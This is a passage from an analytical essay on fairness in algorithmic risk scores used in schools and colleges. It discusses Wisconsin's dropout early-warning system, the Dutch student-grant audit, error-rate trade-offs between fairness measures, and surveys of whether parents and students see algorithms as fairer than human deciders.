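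In *Race After Technology* (2019), which Johnson and Zhang quote, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin wrote that people promote and perceive new technologies as "more objective or progressive than the discriminatory systems of a previous era". If a district used to rely on counsellors who overlooked Black pupils, a risk score looks better by comparison before anyone has measured its errors. The comparison is fair if evidence supports it, but Benjamin's concern is that people may accept the old system's bad reputation in place of that evidence.

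In *Mathematical Intimidation* (2011), the mathematician John Ewing objected to "mathematics employed as a rhetorical weapon", which works because many people are in awe of mathematics and do not understand it. His example was teachers' value-added scores. People know that tests are imperfect, he wrote, but they believe that sophisticated mathematics somehow removes the imperfections.

The Los Angeles Times had recently published such scores for named teachers and called the method "the closest thing available to an objective assessment". Its reporters confronted one teacher whose principal considered her among the most effective in the school. She was surprised by her low score, but then asked what she had to do to raise her average. Ewing contrasted this with research on how much the scores varied from year to year. In five large urban districts, fewer than a third of the teachers who ranked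 in the top fifth one year stayed there the next, and another third dropped into the bottom 40%.

Ewing saw some value in the models but wanted people to use them with care and understand their limits. His evidence for intimidation is weaker than his evidence for instability, because it is an anecdote about one teacher who changed her mind, and she may have had something to learn. Houston's teachers were not intimidated by such scores and sued over them.

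### From fixed rules to acceptance

These critics describe an inference that people seldom spell out:

1. The procedure follows fixed rules, so nobody showed favouritism.
2. Nobody showed favouritism, so the result is unbiased.
3. The result is unbiased, so the people affected should accept it.

The inference from fixed rules to an absence of favouritism is the soundest of the three, but it holds only for the calculation. A program that adds up Dana's absences doesn't take into account who her parents are. People still use discretion when they choose the rule and record the facts that go into it. In Chicago, no child took an IQ test until a teacher had raised a concern, so a teacher who was quicker to refer Black children would have influenced the outcome before the test began. Nevada's schools had similar discretion over which misbehaviour they recorded.

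The absence of favouritism doesn't show that a procedure is unbiased, because "bias" has two meanings. In everyday speech it means an attitude, such as a teacher's dislike of a pupil, while in statistics it means an error that leans in one direction, as when a bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy. Gothenburg's use of straight-line distances involved no favouritism, but the distances were systematically wrong for families who lived across the river from a school. A score that nobody has tampered with can therefore still be less accurate for some people than for others.

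Even an unbiased result may not deserve acceptance. A lottery favours no group, but no parent should accept one to diagnose a disability. Value-added scores could be unbiased across all types of teacher and still vary too much from year to year to justify a dismissal. The purpose of the decision matters too. Peckham pointed out that an employer may turn away someone who will probably do the job badly, whereas a school exists to teach children who would otherwise do badly. An accurate forecast that a seven-year-old will struggle is a reason to help her, but it could not justify sending her to a class that had largely given up on academic work.

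### What formulas do better than people

Personal judgement is not a safe alternative to statistical procedures either. A fixed rule stops a counsellor from giving the last tutoring place to a friend's son or to the child of the parent who complains most. Porter, whose work critics of numbers often cite, said in an interview for Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number* that discretion is especially bad for people seen as different, but that judgement can temper rules. Hirschman and Bosk cite research finding that automated mortgage lending narrowed the racial gap in the United States by taking discretion away from lenders. They also note that minority borrowers later ended up disproportionately in high-cost subprime loans, even when their credit scores matched those of white borrowers.

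Formulas also tend to predict better than experts. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and found that simple statistical rules did at least as well as trained experts in nearly all of them. In one, at the University of Minnesota, counsellors interviewed new students, read their files and predicted their first-year grades. A formula that used only high-school rank and one test score was at least as accurate. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly more accurate in a third to a half of the studies, and experts in 6 to 16%, depending on the method of analysis.

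Consistency explains much of this advantage. A counsellor may weigh the same grades differently on Monday and Friday, or give too much weight to a memorable interview, while a formula treats identical files identically. Meehl recognised that this has a drawback. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight and you learn that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula. Surgery that explained Dana's absences would be a similar case.

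Meehl's successors mostly measured overall accuracy, and the early argument for formulas was that experts were inconsistent and inaccurate, not that they were racially biased. A formula can be more accurate than counsellors on average and still make more mistakes about one group of pupils than about others. The counsellors may also make more mistakes about that group, so a fair comparison needs error rates by group for both.

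California suspended IQ testing for these placements in January 1975, and schools used classroom observation, personal histories and other evidence instead. In 20 districts with most of the state's Black pupils, the Black share of new placements fell from 50% in 1973–74 to 46% in 1976–77. A drop that large was unlikely to occur by chance, but most of the disparity remained without the tests. Peckham thought the new assessments were an improvement, but he also found that apparently nobody had validated them either.

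## How can a neutral-looking procedure produce unequal results?

From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch agency that pays student grants used a simple scoring rule to choose whom to check for improper claims. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and the agency wanted to find those who had not really moved out. The rule used only age, type of education and distance from the parents' address, and gave higher risk scores to younger students, vocational students and those who lived near their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that students with a non-European migration background ended up in the high-risk group more often than others. The disparity went unnoticed for over ten years, during which the agency scored more than 350,000 students. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination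 and announced €61 million in compensation. In European law, indirect discrimination means a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification.

The rule gave the same score to identical answers. The unequal results came from decisions people made before anyone applied the rule, and every automated decision system depends on similar decisions.

### Choices that come before the calculation

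The choice of what a system predicts can produce unequal results. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (Kizilcec and Lee, 2020) describes a college that ranks applicants by their predicted grades. Grades are easy to obtain, but they also reflect who had access to study materials and whether the graders were biased, so even a model that predicts them perfectly will carry those influences into admissions. Early warning systems have a similar problem. They usually predict who will drop out, while a school wants to know whom it can help. A boy who plans to leave school to work in the family business may be at very high risk of dropping out but get no benefit from a tutor.

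The model then learns from old records, so a group's past can outweigh what a particular student is doing now. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two invented students, based on fieldwork and patterns in a college's data. One is a 19-year-old who is the first in her family to attend college. She is coping well, but the model flags her largely because of her postcode, her source of funding and her parents' education. The other is an international student struggling with coursework in his third language. Earlier international students mostly finished, so the model gives him a good score, and his adviser does not hear about him until he fails to register for the next term.

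Records also have gaps, which are rarely random. Colleges know how students performed only in the courses they let them take, so a model used to decide who is ready for college-level English is built without data on how students sent to remedial classes would have done in it. Bergman, Kopko and Rodriguez (2021) estimated in *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* that these missing data nearly doubled the prediction error for English but made almost no difference for mathematics.

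The data also have a gap for new students, who have no college grades yet. Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, used the records of Virginia's community colleges to build two models, one to predict whether a student would complete a course and the other to predict whether a student would earn a degree or certificate. Black and white students with the same predicted chance did not do equally well, and the discrepancy was more than twice as large among first-time students as among returning ones. Black students tended to have shorter enrolment histories, so the models had less data about them.

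European privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, so an agency may be unable to check its own rule for ethnic bias. Holstege and colleagues tested a program that searches for groups a rule treats unusually, without ethnic data. In the Dutch records, it picked out a group with many vocational students and many students who lived near their parents, which mostly repeated criteria already in the rule. The auditors still needed figures from the national statistics office to show that the burden fell on students with a non-European background.

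### Race as an input, and what happens without it

The choice of inputs can favour one group even when every input sounds academic. Kizilcec and Lee give the example of a model that credits applicants for grades in Advanced Placement courses, college-level classes that some American high schools offer. Students whose schools don't offer these courses cannot earn the credit, and such schools are more common in poor districts.

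Other systems use race directly. In 2021 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, examined Navigate, an EAB product that more than 500 American colleges and universities used to advise students. At nearly all of the universities it examined, race was an input to the risk score, and at several, EAB's documents listed it as a "high impact predictor". At four universities, the software rated Black students high-risk at two to four times the rate of white students. Three of the four told The Markup that they did not know exactly how EAB weighed race. Feathers reported that the models learned from each university's own past student outcomes, covering anywhere from two to more than ten years.

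Texas A&M University removed the scores from its advisers' screens and asked EAB for models without race, according to The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops "Race" from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021). EAB replied that its clients disagreed about the value of demographic data and that it was reviewing the matter with them. The ratios show that universities were giving advisers a score partly determined by race, in some cases without the administrators' knowledge. Determining how often the scores were wrong would also require each student's eventual result.

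Removing race from a model's inputs may do little to prevent unequal results. Iris Palmer, an adviser at the think tank New America, told The Markup that a model can infer race from a combination of postcode, high school and family income. Virginia's two models used neither race nor any of those inputs, but Bird and colleagues still found bias in both. Nine of the ten most important inputs to the course model differed on average between Black and white students.

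Adding race reduced bias in the course model but increased it in the degree model, although the same team had built both from the same colleges' records. A policy of always including race, or always excluding it, would therefore have made one of the models more biased. Supporters of leaving race out can still object to scoring otherwise identical students differently because of their race, regardless of the effect on error rates.

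The choice of threshold can also look technical. Perdomo and colleagues report that Wisconsin set its high-risk threshold early in the programme to get a suitable number of pupils into each category. In Virginia, the threshold also affected the amount of bias. The bias would have been nearly four times as large if colleges had used the degree model to help the tenth of students with the lowest scores rather than the bottom half. An audit that tests a model at one threshold may therefore miss a problem that appears when a college with less money helps fewer students.

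### Why one score can be fair and unfair at once

Even with perfect records and carefully chosen inputs, two reasonable ideas of fairness can conflict. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 pupils. In both, half of the flagged pupils go on to fail, as do 10% of the unflagged pupils, so a teacher who sees a flag can draw the same conclusion about a pupil from either group. The groups differ only in how many pupils the system flags, with 500 in Group A and 100 in Group B.

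| | Flagged and fail | Flagged but pass | Not flagged but fail | Not flagged and pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 250 | 250 | 50 | 450 |
| Group B | 50 | 50 | 90 | 810 |

The system flags 250 of the 700 pupils in Group A who pass, a false alarm rate of 36%. In Group B, it flags 50 of the 860 who pass, or 6%. The miss rates differ in the other direction. The system misses 50 of the 300 failing pupils in Group A, or 17%, and 90 of the 140 in Group B, or 64%. A parent in Group A can correctly complain that pupils there who would have passed are about six times as likely to be flagged as those in Group B. The school can also correctly reply that a flag means the same thing in both groups, since half of the flagged pupils in each group fail.

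The cause is that 30% of Group A fails and only 14% of Group B. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that connects the quantities:

false alarm rate = (failing pupils ÷ passing pupils) × (wrong flags ÷ right flags) × (1 − miss rate)

Multiplying the number of failing pupils by the share the system catches gives the number of correct flags. Multiplying that by the number of wrong flags per correct flag gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the number of passing pupils gives the false alarm rate. For Group A, the rate is 300/700 × 250/250 × 250/300, or about 36%.

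If a flag means the same in both groups, the middle term is the same. If the school also equalises the miss rates, the false alarm rates must differ, because the first term is 0.43 for Group A and 0.16 for Group B.

To equalise the miss rates, the school would have to miss only 17% of Group B's failing pupils, which means finding about 67 more of them among the 900 without a flag. If the model can't tell those 900 apart, the school would have to flag roughly 670 more pupils to find those 67. About 15% of Group B's flags would then be correct, and the group's false alarm rate would rise from 6% to about 76%. A model that could rank the 900 would do better, but the formula would still apply.

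Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the score rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants high-risk. Defenders of the score answered that Black and white defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in these data reoffended, a score with that property was bound to have unequal error rates.

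Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version. They required a given score to correspond to the same likelihood of the predicted problem in each group. They also required the average score to be equal across groups, both among people who have the problem and among people who do not. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same rate of the problem, and it can nearly meet them only if one of those cases is nearly true. The proof applies to any method of producing scores, so a counsellor who estimates risks from experience faces the same conflict.

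The theorem does not justify every disparity. Gaps in error rates much larger than the arithmetic requires may come from bad data or poor inputs, which people can improve. A school that taught Group A better would also narrow the difference in failure rates that causes the conflict.

### Wisconsin's dropout scores

The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which the state launched in 2012. Graduation rates in the state were already very unequal. In 2019–20 more than 94% of white pupils graduated on time, compared with 75% of Black pupils.

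The Markup reported in 2023 that a 2021 analysis by the state's Department of Public Instruction had found a false alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils, and 18 points higher for Hispanic pupils, than for white pupils. The department had known this for about two years while schools continued to receive the scores.

Perdomo and colleagues, using the department's data, found a bias that seems to run in the opposite direction. They studied about 215,000 pupils who had received scores in eighth grade and whose results were known. Overall the scores ranked pupils reasonably well, and the moderate-risk group's graduation rate of 83% fell between those of the low-risk and high-risk groups. The scores underestimated nearly everyone's chance of graduating, but they underestimated white pupils' chances the most. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80%, white pupils scored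 around 35 out of 100 and other pupils nearly 60. A counsellor who worked up the list from the lowest score would have reached these white pupils before the others, although their risk was the same.

Both findings can be true. Black pupils had lower scores overall, so more of them fell below the cutoff, including many who went on to graduate. But at any given score, pupils who were not white were more likely to drop out than white pupils. If the state had corrected the scores so that each one meant the same risk for everyone, it would have moved more Black pupils into the high-risk group relative to white pupils, and the gap in false alarms would probably have grown.

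To test whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and just below the cutoff. These pupils are almost identical except that some were labeled high-risk and others moderate-risk, so a difference in their graduation rates probably comes from the label. Because only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the cutoff to include, the estimated gain of five points was very uncertain. The Markup had reported that the algorithms did not work, citing an earlier draft in which the researchers found no evidence of a benefit. The revised paper supports a weaker conclusion, and only for pupils near the cutoff, so it cannot show whether a label helped a child with a score of 30.

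Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on everything in the records and another only on facts about a pupil's school, district and community, such as the school's size and local incomes. They used each model to select the 11% of pupils with the highest predicted risk, the same share the state labelled high-risk. The on-time graduation rate was 61% among pupils selected with the full model and 68% among those selected with the school-level model. Perdomo and colleagues argue that if some form of help raises a pupil's chance of graduating by five points, giving it to either group would have the same effect on the state's graduation rate.

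That argument assumes that the help works equally well for both groups. If it helps only pupils who would otherwise fail to graduate on time, the full model is better, because 39 of every 100 pupils it picks are in that group, compared with 32 for the school-level model. The school-level model also gives every pupil in the same setting the same score, so it misses a struggling pupil in a successful school. But unlike an individual score, it can be used to justify smaller classes or better buildings. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts.

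In a statement quoted by PBS Wisconsin in May 2023, the department defended the system by saying that it used the past to predict the future "in order to change course in the present". On this view, the model should include race and family income because they help direct support to pupils whom schools have served badly, and a high-risk label entitles a pupil to a counsellor's time. This defence is coherent, and it would answer much of the complaint about false alarms if the label reliably brought help, but the state did not track whether it did. Perdomo and colleagues cite a trial elsewhere in the Midwest, in which about half of 73 schools were randomly assigned to adopt an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no improvement in suspensions or low grades.

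### Attempts to correct college predictions

The same pattern of errors appears in national data. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023), in *Inside the Black Box*, used a survey of Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002 and selected those who went to a four-year college. They trained four common types of model to predict who would hold a bachelor's degree eight years after the normal end of high school. The models were right 77% of the time on average. One of them, with no correction for bias, produced these results:

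| | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned a degree | 56% | 63% | 72% | 73% |
| False alarm rate (earned a degree, but the model predicted failure) | 19% | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| Miss rate (did not earn a degree, but the model predicted success) | 33% | 28% | 65% | 73% |

The model underestimated successful Black and Hispanic students and overestimated unsuccessful white and Asian ones. These percentages also imply that a prediction of failure was right for about three quarters of the Black students who received one, but for only just over half of the white students. Judged by that measure alone, the model might seem too lenient on Black students. Bird and colleagues found a similar conflict between measures in Virginia. False alarm rates suggested that the models were too pessimistic about Black students, while a comparison of students with equal scores suggested that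 they were too optimistic. The researchers preferred the second measure because it shows who narrowly misses out on help when a college has a limited number of tutors.

Gándara and colleagues tried four corrections. One gave successful Black and Hispanic students more weight in the training data and barely helped, which suggests that their scarcity in the records was not the main problem. Bird and colleagues also got little benefit from training on a sample with extra Black students. Altering the other inputs to weaken their connection with race worked better, especially for Black students. The most effective correction made fairness a goal of training alongside accuracy. Gándara and Anahideh (2025) report in *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* that methods of this kind cut the false alarm rate for Hispanic students from 21% to about 2%. None of the four corrections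 removed the disparities on every measure. The corrections also required dividing students into an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, which put Black and Hispanic students together even though the models treated them differently.

A college that buys its system usually can't change how the vendor trains it and can only adjust the scores afterwards. McConvey and colleagues tested six such adjustments on 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They used their own model but worked without access to its internals, as a college would with a vendor's system. The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing them, and small, marginalised groups remained badly served. Two adjustments favoured groups that were already doing well, because the researchers' versions used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged.

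McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for this result, in which the measures on a college's dashboard move closer together but the students the system misjudges are no better off. They studied one college under simulated restrictions and present their findings as indicative. Another adjustment might work better at another college, but that college would have to count the errors in each group to find out.

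### When a flag helps and when it harms

Which of these errors matters more depends on what happens to the people a system flags. If a flag brings tutoring, Group B in the example has the stronger complaint, because 90 of its 140 failing pupils get no tutor. If a flag keeps a pupil out of an advanced course, Group A has the stronger complaint, because 250 of its pupils who would have passed lose their places, compared with 50 in Group B. The model and its error rates are the same in both cases. Chouldechova makes the same distinction in criminal justice, where a high score may lead to a longer sentence or to a place on a programme that helps people avoid reoffending.

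Gándara and Anahideh apply it to colleges. A model that wrongly predicts failure for Black and Hispanic students could lead colleges to deny them admission or steer them away from demanding courses. If colleges used the same model to offer support, they would spend money on some of these students who do not need it and overlook white and Asian students who do. The Dutch grant rule was plainly harmful, since a high score brought a student an investigation and no benefit.

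Navigate showed advisers a student's risk in her chosen subject, and its Major Explorer feature showed how that risk would fall if she switched to another. An adviser might respond to a Black engineering student's score by giving her extra attention or by suggesting she study something easier. Experts told The Markup that the feature was likely to push Black students out of science and mathematics. The Markup had no data on how many students had changed subject as a result, so the size of this effect is unknown.

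A label may also change how teachers see a pupil, or how the pupil sees herself. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), a young person who had attended schools on Milwaukee's north side described being shocked that an algorithm used race to predict pupils' futures. The same person suggested using the predictions to improve schools in high-risk areas instead of labelling children. Perdomo and colleagues proposed something similar on statistical grounds.

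Whether an algorithm makes a decision fairer also depends on what it replaces. Colleges commonly use placement tests to decide who must take remedial classes, and a wrong decision wastes a student's time and money. Bergman and colleagues compared these tests with an algorithm. The tests discriminated substantially more against Black and Hispanic students than the algorithm did. Students placed by the algorithm earned more college credits, at a lower cost to themselves and the government.

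## Do people accept a decision more readily when an algorithm makes it?

An algorithm's fairness and people's opinion of it both depend partly on what it replaces. Critics argue that an algorithm's apparent objectivity makes unequal results easier to accept. For that to be true, people must see algorithms as fairer than the alternatives and keep seeing them that way after learning that one is biased, and this opinion must make them less likely to protest. Researchers have plenty of evidence on whether people see algorithms as fairer, a little on whether that opinion survives learning of bias, and almost none on whether it reduces protest.

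### How parents would share out tutors

In November 2021 Johnson and Zhang described an invented school district to a nationally representative sample of Americans, 4,378 of whom were or had been parents of schoolchildren. Many of the district's ninth-graders had fallen behind during the pandemic, and the district could afford tutors for only 15% of them. Its analysts proposed a model that would use ten years of test scores, grades, attendance and family finances to identify pupils likely to fail the year. Counsellors would then assign tutors to the pupils the model recommended.

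Each parent compared this model with one randomly chosen method that the district was already using. All the methods used academic performance and family finances, so they differed mainly in how they used that information.

| The district's existing method | Parents who called the model fairer |
|---|---|
| Parents request a tutor | 54% |
| Counsellors use their judgement and knowledge of the pupils | 56% |
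| Counsellors apply a cutoff for test scores and family income | 61% |
| A lottery gives pupils in need better odds | 81% |

Overall, 63% of parents called the model fairer, but the average is about 57% without the lottery comparison. The preference was also weak. Parents rated their certainty on a five-point scale, where 3 meant unsure and 5 meant the model was definitely fairer. The average rating was 3.57 when the model was compared with the lottery and no higher than 3.17 in any other comparison.

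Parents disliked the lottery because they wanted tutors to go to the pupils who needed them most, and one wrote that it "may miss a student that really needs it". Their dislike fits poorly with the theory that people trust numbers because numbers leave no room for favour, since a lottery leaves less room for favour than almost any other procedure. Some parents also preferred the model to the cutoff because they thought the model took more information into account. The model therefore appealed to parents at least partly because they assumed it was accurate, though nobody had shown them that it was.

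Parents disagreed much more about whether a decision should be impersonal. Johnson and Zhang coded 422 written explanations by hand and used a large language model to code about 3,900 more. Among parents who raised the issue when comparing the algorithm with counsellors or parents' requests, nearly all who preferred the algorithm saw its impersonality as an advantage, and nearly all who preferred people saw it as a fault. One parent called the algorithm "a neutral party", while another objected that it "doesn't SEE what's going on".

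Parents disagreed along educational and political lines. Among those with a college degree, 70% thought the model fairer than parents' requests, compared with 40% of those with no more than a high-school education. When the model was compared with counsellors, the figures were 64% and 48%. Results by income were similar. 62% of liberals and 32% of conservatives thought the model fairer than parents' requests, but there was no such political divide when the model was compared with counsellors. Race made little consistent difference.

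Johnson and Zhang had expected poorer and less educated parents to be more likely to prefer a model. Earlier research found that schools respond more readily to well-off parents who press their case, which gave poorer parents good reason to want one. Instead, they tended to favour the methods that probably serve them worse. Better-educated liberal parents reasoned much like the reformers who promote early warning systems. An official who assumes that the public shares their faith in impersonal data will be wrong about many of the families a tutoring programme is meant to help.

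### After parents read about the bias

Every parent then read an update saying that the district had adopted the model and noticed a problem after a year. The model worked well for pupils who had been in the district since elementary school, but it wrongly rated pupils who moved often as having little need because it lacked test scores and grades from their old districts. Many of these pupils came from poorer families, and the model never recommended a tutor for them. Johnson and Zhang then asked which method the district should use.

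After reading that the model consistently failed a group of poor children, 43% of parents still recommended it, down from a majority. Of those who had originally called it fairer, 37% now recommended against it, while nearly two thirds stood by it. Johnson and Zhang's introduction says that most of these supporters turned against the model, but their results do not support this. The findings give the critics some support, though they also show that evidence of bias can change a substantial number of minds.

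It is harder to tell how much of the change the evidence caused, because the question also changed. Parents first said which method was fairer, then which one the district should use. Someone might think counsellors fairer but recommend the model because it saves time. Every parent also read the update, so no group answered the second question without it. Johnson and Zhang add that a clearly marked update, followed immediately by a question, probably made parents more negative about the model than subtler news would have. Real news of bias may arrive late, as it did in Wisconsin, or not at all.

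A more basic problem is that no parent read about bias in the existing method. Critics claim that people accept bias from an algorithm more readily than the same bias from a person. To test that claim, some parents would have to read that counsellors had overlooked the pupils who moved often. Parents who still supported the model may have assumed that counsellors would miss those pupils too, or that the district could obtain the missing records.

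Research on criminal justice comes closer to a direct test. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviews 39 studies. One of them (A. J. Wang, 2018) found that people were more willing to accept discriminatory outcomes when they attributed them to an algorithm rather than a person, as the critics would predict. But the same study found that people considered human decisions fairer overall, so an algorithm may make discrimination more acceptable even to people who would rather not use one. It would take a similar experiment with schools to show whether the finding applies there.

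Parents closest to the harm were the most likely to turn against the tutoring model. About 44% of its initial supporters with no more than a high-school education later recommended against it, compared with 34% of those with a college degree. Supporters with incomes below $30,000 were about eight percentage points more likely to do so than those with incomes above $100,000. Liberals and conservatives did not differ clearly. Johnson and Zhang warn that this pattern could help biased systems survive, because the most influential people respond least to information about bias.

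### Impartial deciders and preferred deciders

People can believe that an algorithm is unbiased without thinking it much fairer than human decision-makers. In *Implications of AI (Un-)Fairness in Higher Education Admissions*, Marcinkowski, Kieslich and colleagues (2020) surveyed 304 students at a German university. The students read about the committees that currently allocate places on oversubscribed courses and an AI system that could replace them, then rated both on a five-point scale. Average agreement that the procedure was unbiased was 4.16 for the algorithm and 2.36 for the committees. The averages for whether the selection was fair were much closer, at 3.42 and 2.97.

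These students were judging a hypothetical system, and nobody had told them it was biased. Students may also feel differently about AI that judges them than about AI in general. DIID, an internet research institute at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, surveyed a representative sample of the university's students and reported that most favoured AI in administration but were critical of its use for decisions about themselves.

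*Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) shows most clearly that people can think a decider is impartial without wanting it to decide. The researchers asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where a manager would decide and one where an AI program would. On average, people rated the AI as more impartial, at 4.18 on a scale from −10 to 10, where positive numbers favored the AI. Yet 76.7% wanted the manager to decide. People thought they had a better chance of getting the job that way, and one complained that the machine would not take account of "my charm".

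Claudy and colleagues then had 369 people choose between a biased person and a program that ignored characteristics such as race and social class to make a decision about university admission, hiring, layoffs or loans. When the bias was likely to favour them, 63% chose the person. This fell to 37% when they did not know which way the bias would go, and to 19% when it was likely to count against them. The pattern was similar for all four decisions.

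That result seems to conflict with less-educated American parents' preference for counsellors and parents' requests, since those methods may well put them at a disadvantage. This may be because Claudy and colleagues told people outright that the human decider was likely to be biased against them, while the parents had to work that out for themselves. Some parents may also have trusted a counsellor they knew more than an unfamiliar model.

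Adding a person to an automated procedure can make it seem fairer. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked 1,598 Americans recruited online to rate the fairness of a school admissions procedure from 1 to 7. Each participant read one of four versions, in which an admissions board or a computer estimated applicants' chances of graduating.

| Who assesses the applicants | Average fairness rating |
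|---|---|
| The board alone | 5.15 |
| The computer, and the board always makes its own assessment too | 5.29 |
| The computer, and the board only sometimes makes its own assessment | 4.86 |
| The computer alone, with no possibility of a human override | 4.70 |

The difference between the top two ratings could easily be due to chance, but both were clearly higher than the other two. The same people also rated procedures for sending police to high-crime areas and for placing refugees. Across all three settings, they rated the combination of a computer and a full human assessment as clearly the fairest and the computer alone as the least fair. Even the computer alone scored above the midpoint of 4, so people did not reject it outright.

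People considered the computer less fair than a human decider, even though they expected it to be about as accurate. They gave the highest rating to a procedure in which a person always makes a separate assessment. This safeguard is much weaker if that person tends to defer to the machine, as teachers may do with AI marks.

### Why the results conflict

Fourteen of the studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed compared human and algorithmic decisions. Some found that people considered algorithms fairer, some found the reverse, and some found no difference. The review's search ended in March 2021, but later research has not resolved the disagreement.

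The findings conflict partly because the studies compare algorithms with different alternatives. Johnson and Zhang's model would have looked far more popular if they had compared it only with a lottery. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that the preference for a human decider disappeared for police deployment, where an officer alone was rated 4.51 and a computer alone 4.50. They suggest that distrust of the police may explain this. A survey might likewise find more support for algorithms at a school whose counsellors have a poor reputation than at one where parents like the staff.

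Differences in how the questions were asked could also help to explain why admissions by algorithm did well in one study and badly in the other, although the people and countries differed too. The students in Marcinkowski and colleagues' study rated a committee and an algorithm side by side, and one of the two statements they rated was about bias, where algorithms have their best reputation. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's respondents saw only one procedure and rated its overall fairness.

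In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany official decisions with either an official's signature or a statement that the process was fully automated. One of the decisions was about a student's application for a master's course. When the decision came without reasons, people rated the human version about half a point fairer on a seven-point scale. When it came with reasons specific to the applicant, the difference fell to less than a tenth of a point. Some of the apparent dislike of algorithms may therefore be a dislike of unexplained decisions.

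The effect of the stakes is less consistent. Starke and colleagues describe one study in which people considered algorithms fairer than humans for high-impact decisions in health and justice. In other studies, people preferred humans to make decisions that were complex or called for judgement, and many important decisions in education are like that. People may also view an algorithm that gives struggling pupils a tutor differently from one that ranks pupils for a prize. Johnson and Zhang wonder whether the well-educated liberal parents who supported their model would still support it if it chose who got into a selective school.

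Most of these studies also asked for opinions before people knew the outcome. The parents did not know whether the model would give their child a tutor, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's respondents rated procedures without seeing a result. Schools usually hear complaints after a decision, from people who know what they have lost.

Esch, Fares and colleagues, in *AI-Based Decision Making* (2026), studied what students thought after a real decision. At the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt, 329 students in 39 courses ranked the topics they wanted for presentations or projects. In randomly chosen courses, the lecturer said an AI would allocate the topics. In the others, lecturers said they would do it themselves and took a two- or three-minute break to make this believable. In fact, the same conventional matching algorithm allocated the topics in every course, so only the students'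 beliefs about who decided differed.

Those beliefs had no detectable effect on how fair students considered the allocation, how much they trusted the decider, or how satisfied or outraged they felt. On a five-point scale, average fairness ratings ranged from 3.66 to 3.79 across the four groups. Unlike a conventional test, the method Esch and colleagues used can provide evidence that there is no effect. They calculated that the fairness ratings were about five times as likely if the decider made no difference as if it did. Telling students that the process was fair made no difference either.

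Students' opinions of the process were strongly associated with whether they liked their topic, and those who rated the result as favourable also rated the process as fairer. The direction of cause is uncertain, because Esch and colleagues did not assign good and bad topics at random, and students who thought the process unfair may have judged their topics more harshly. A disappointing presentation topic is also a small loss compared with a rejected university application. Still, the experiment shows that an AI label alone does not necessarily make a decision more acceptable, even to people with something at stake.

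Finally, results depend on whose bias the researchers mention. Claudy and colleagues told participants about a prejudiced person and described the program as impartial, and most participants chose the program when the person was prejudiced against them. Johnson and Zhang described a flaw in the model but none in the alternatives, and support for the model fell.

### From opinions to protest

A parent may think a model unfair and do nothing about it, or think it fair in principle and appeal when it rejects her child. The studies differ in how much they can reveal about each part of the critics' claim:

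| | Do people see algorithms as fairer? | Does that opinion survive evidence of algorithmic bias? | Does it reduce protest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Zhang | Can test | Can test in part, without a comparison with human bias | Cannot test |
| Marcinkowski and colleagues | Can test | Cannot test | Can test only intentions |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | Can test | Cannot test | Cannot test |
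| Claudy and colleagues | Can test impartiality and preference | Cannot test | Cannot test |
| Henning and Langenbach | Can test | Cannot test | Cannot test |
| Esch and colleagues | Can test after a real decision | Cannot test | Can test only feelings of outrage |

Marcinkowski and colleagues asked students to imagine that an algorithm had rejected their application. Their average willingness to oppose the system, such as by signing a petition or joining a demonstration, was 2.62 out of 5. Willingness was about 0.35 points lower for each extra point students gave the algorithm's selections for fairness, and about 0.15 points lower for each extra point they gave for lack of bias.

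This is the link the critics describe, but it is only a correlation. A general dislike of AI could make students both rate the system as unfair and want to protest against it. The students also did not say how they would respond to rejection by a committee, so the survey cannot show whether an algorithm would face less protest than the committee it replaced. Students may also be more willing to say they would sign a petition than to actually sign one.

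Esch and colleagues found that students did not report less outrage when they believed an AI, rather than the lecturer, had chosen their course topics. Average outrage was 2.10 and 2.13 in the two AI groups and 2.01 and 1.77 in the two lecturer groups, and the statistical evidence favoured no difference. However, feeling outrage about a course topic is very different from suing or marching over a decision.

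A better test would use a real decision with more at stake. A university could use the same procedure for all its applicants, vary at random whether the decision letter attributed the result to a committee or an algorithm, and count how many people in each group appealed. It would have to avoid deceiving applicants, perhaps by involving both the committee and the algorithm in every decision and varying only which one the letter emphasised.

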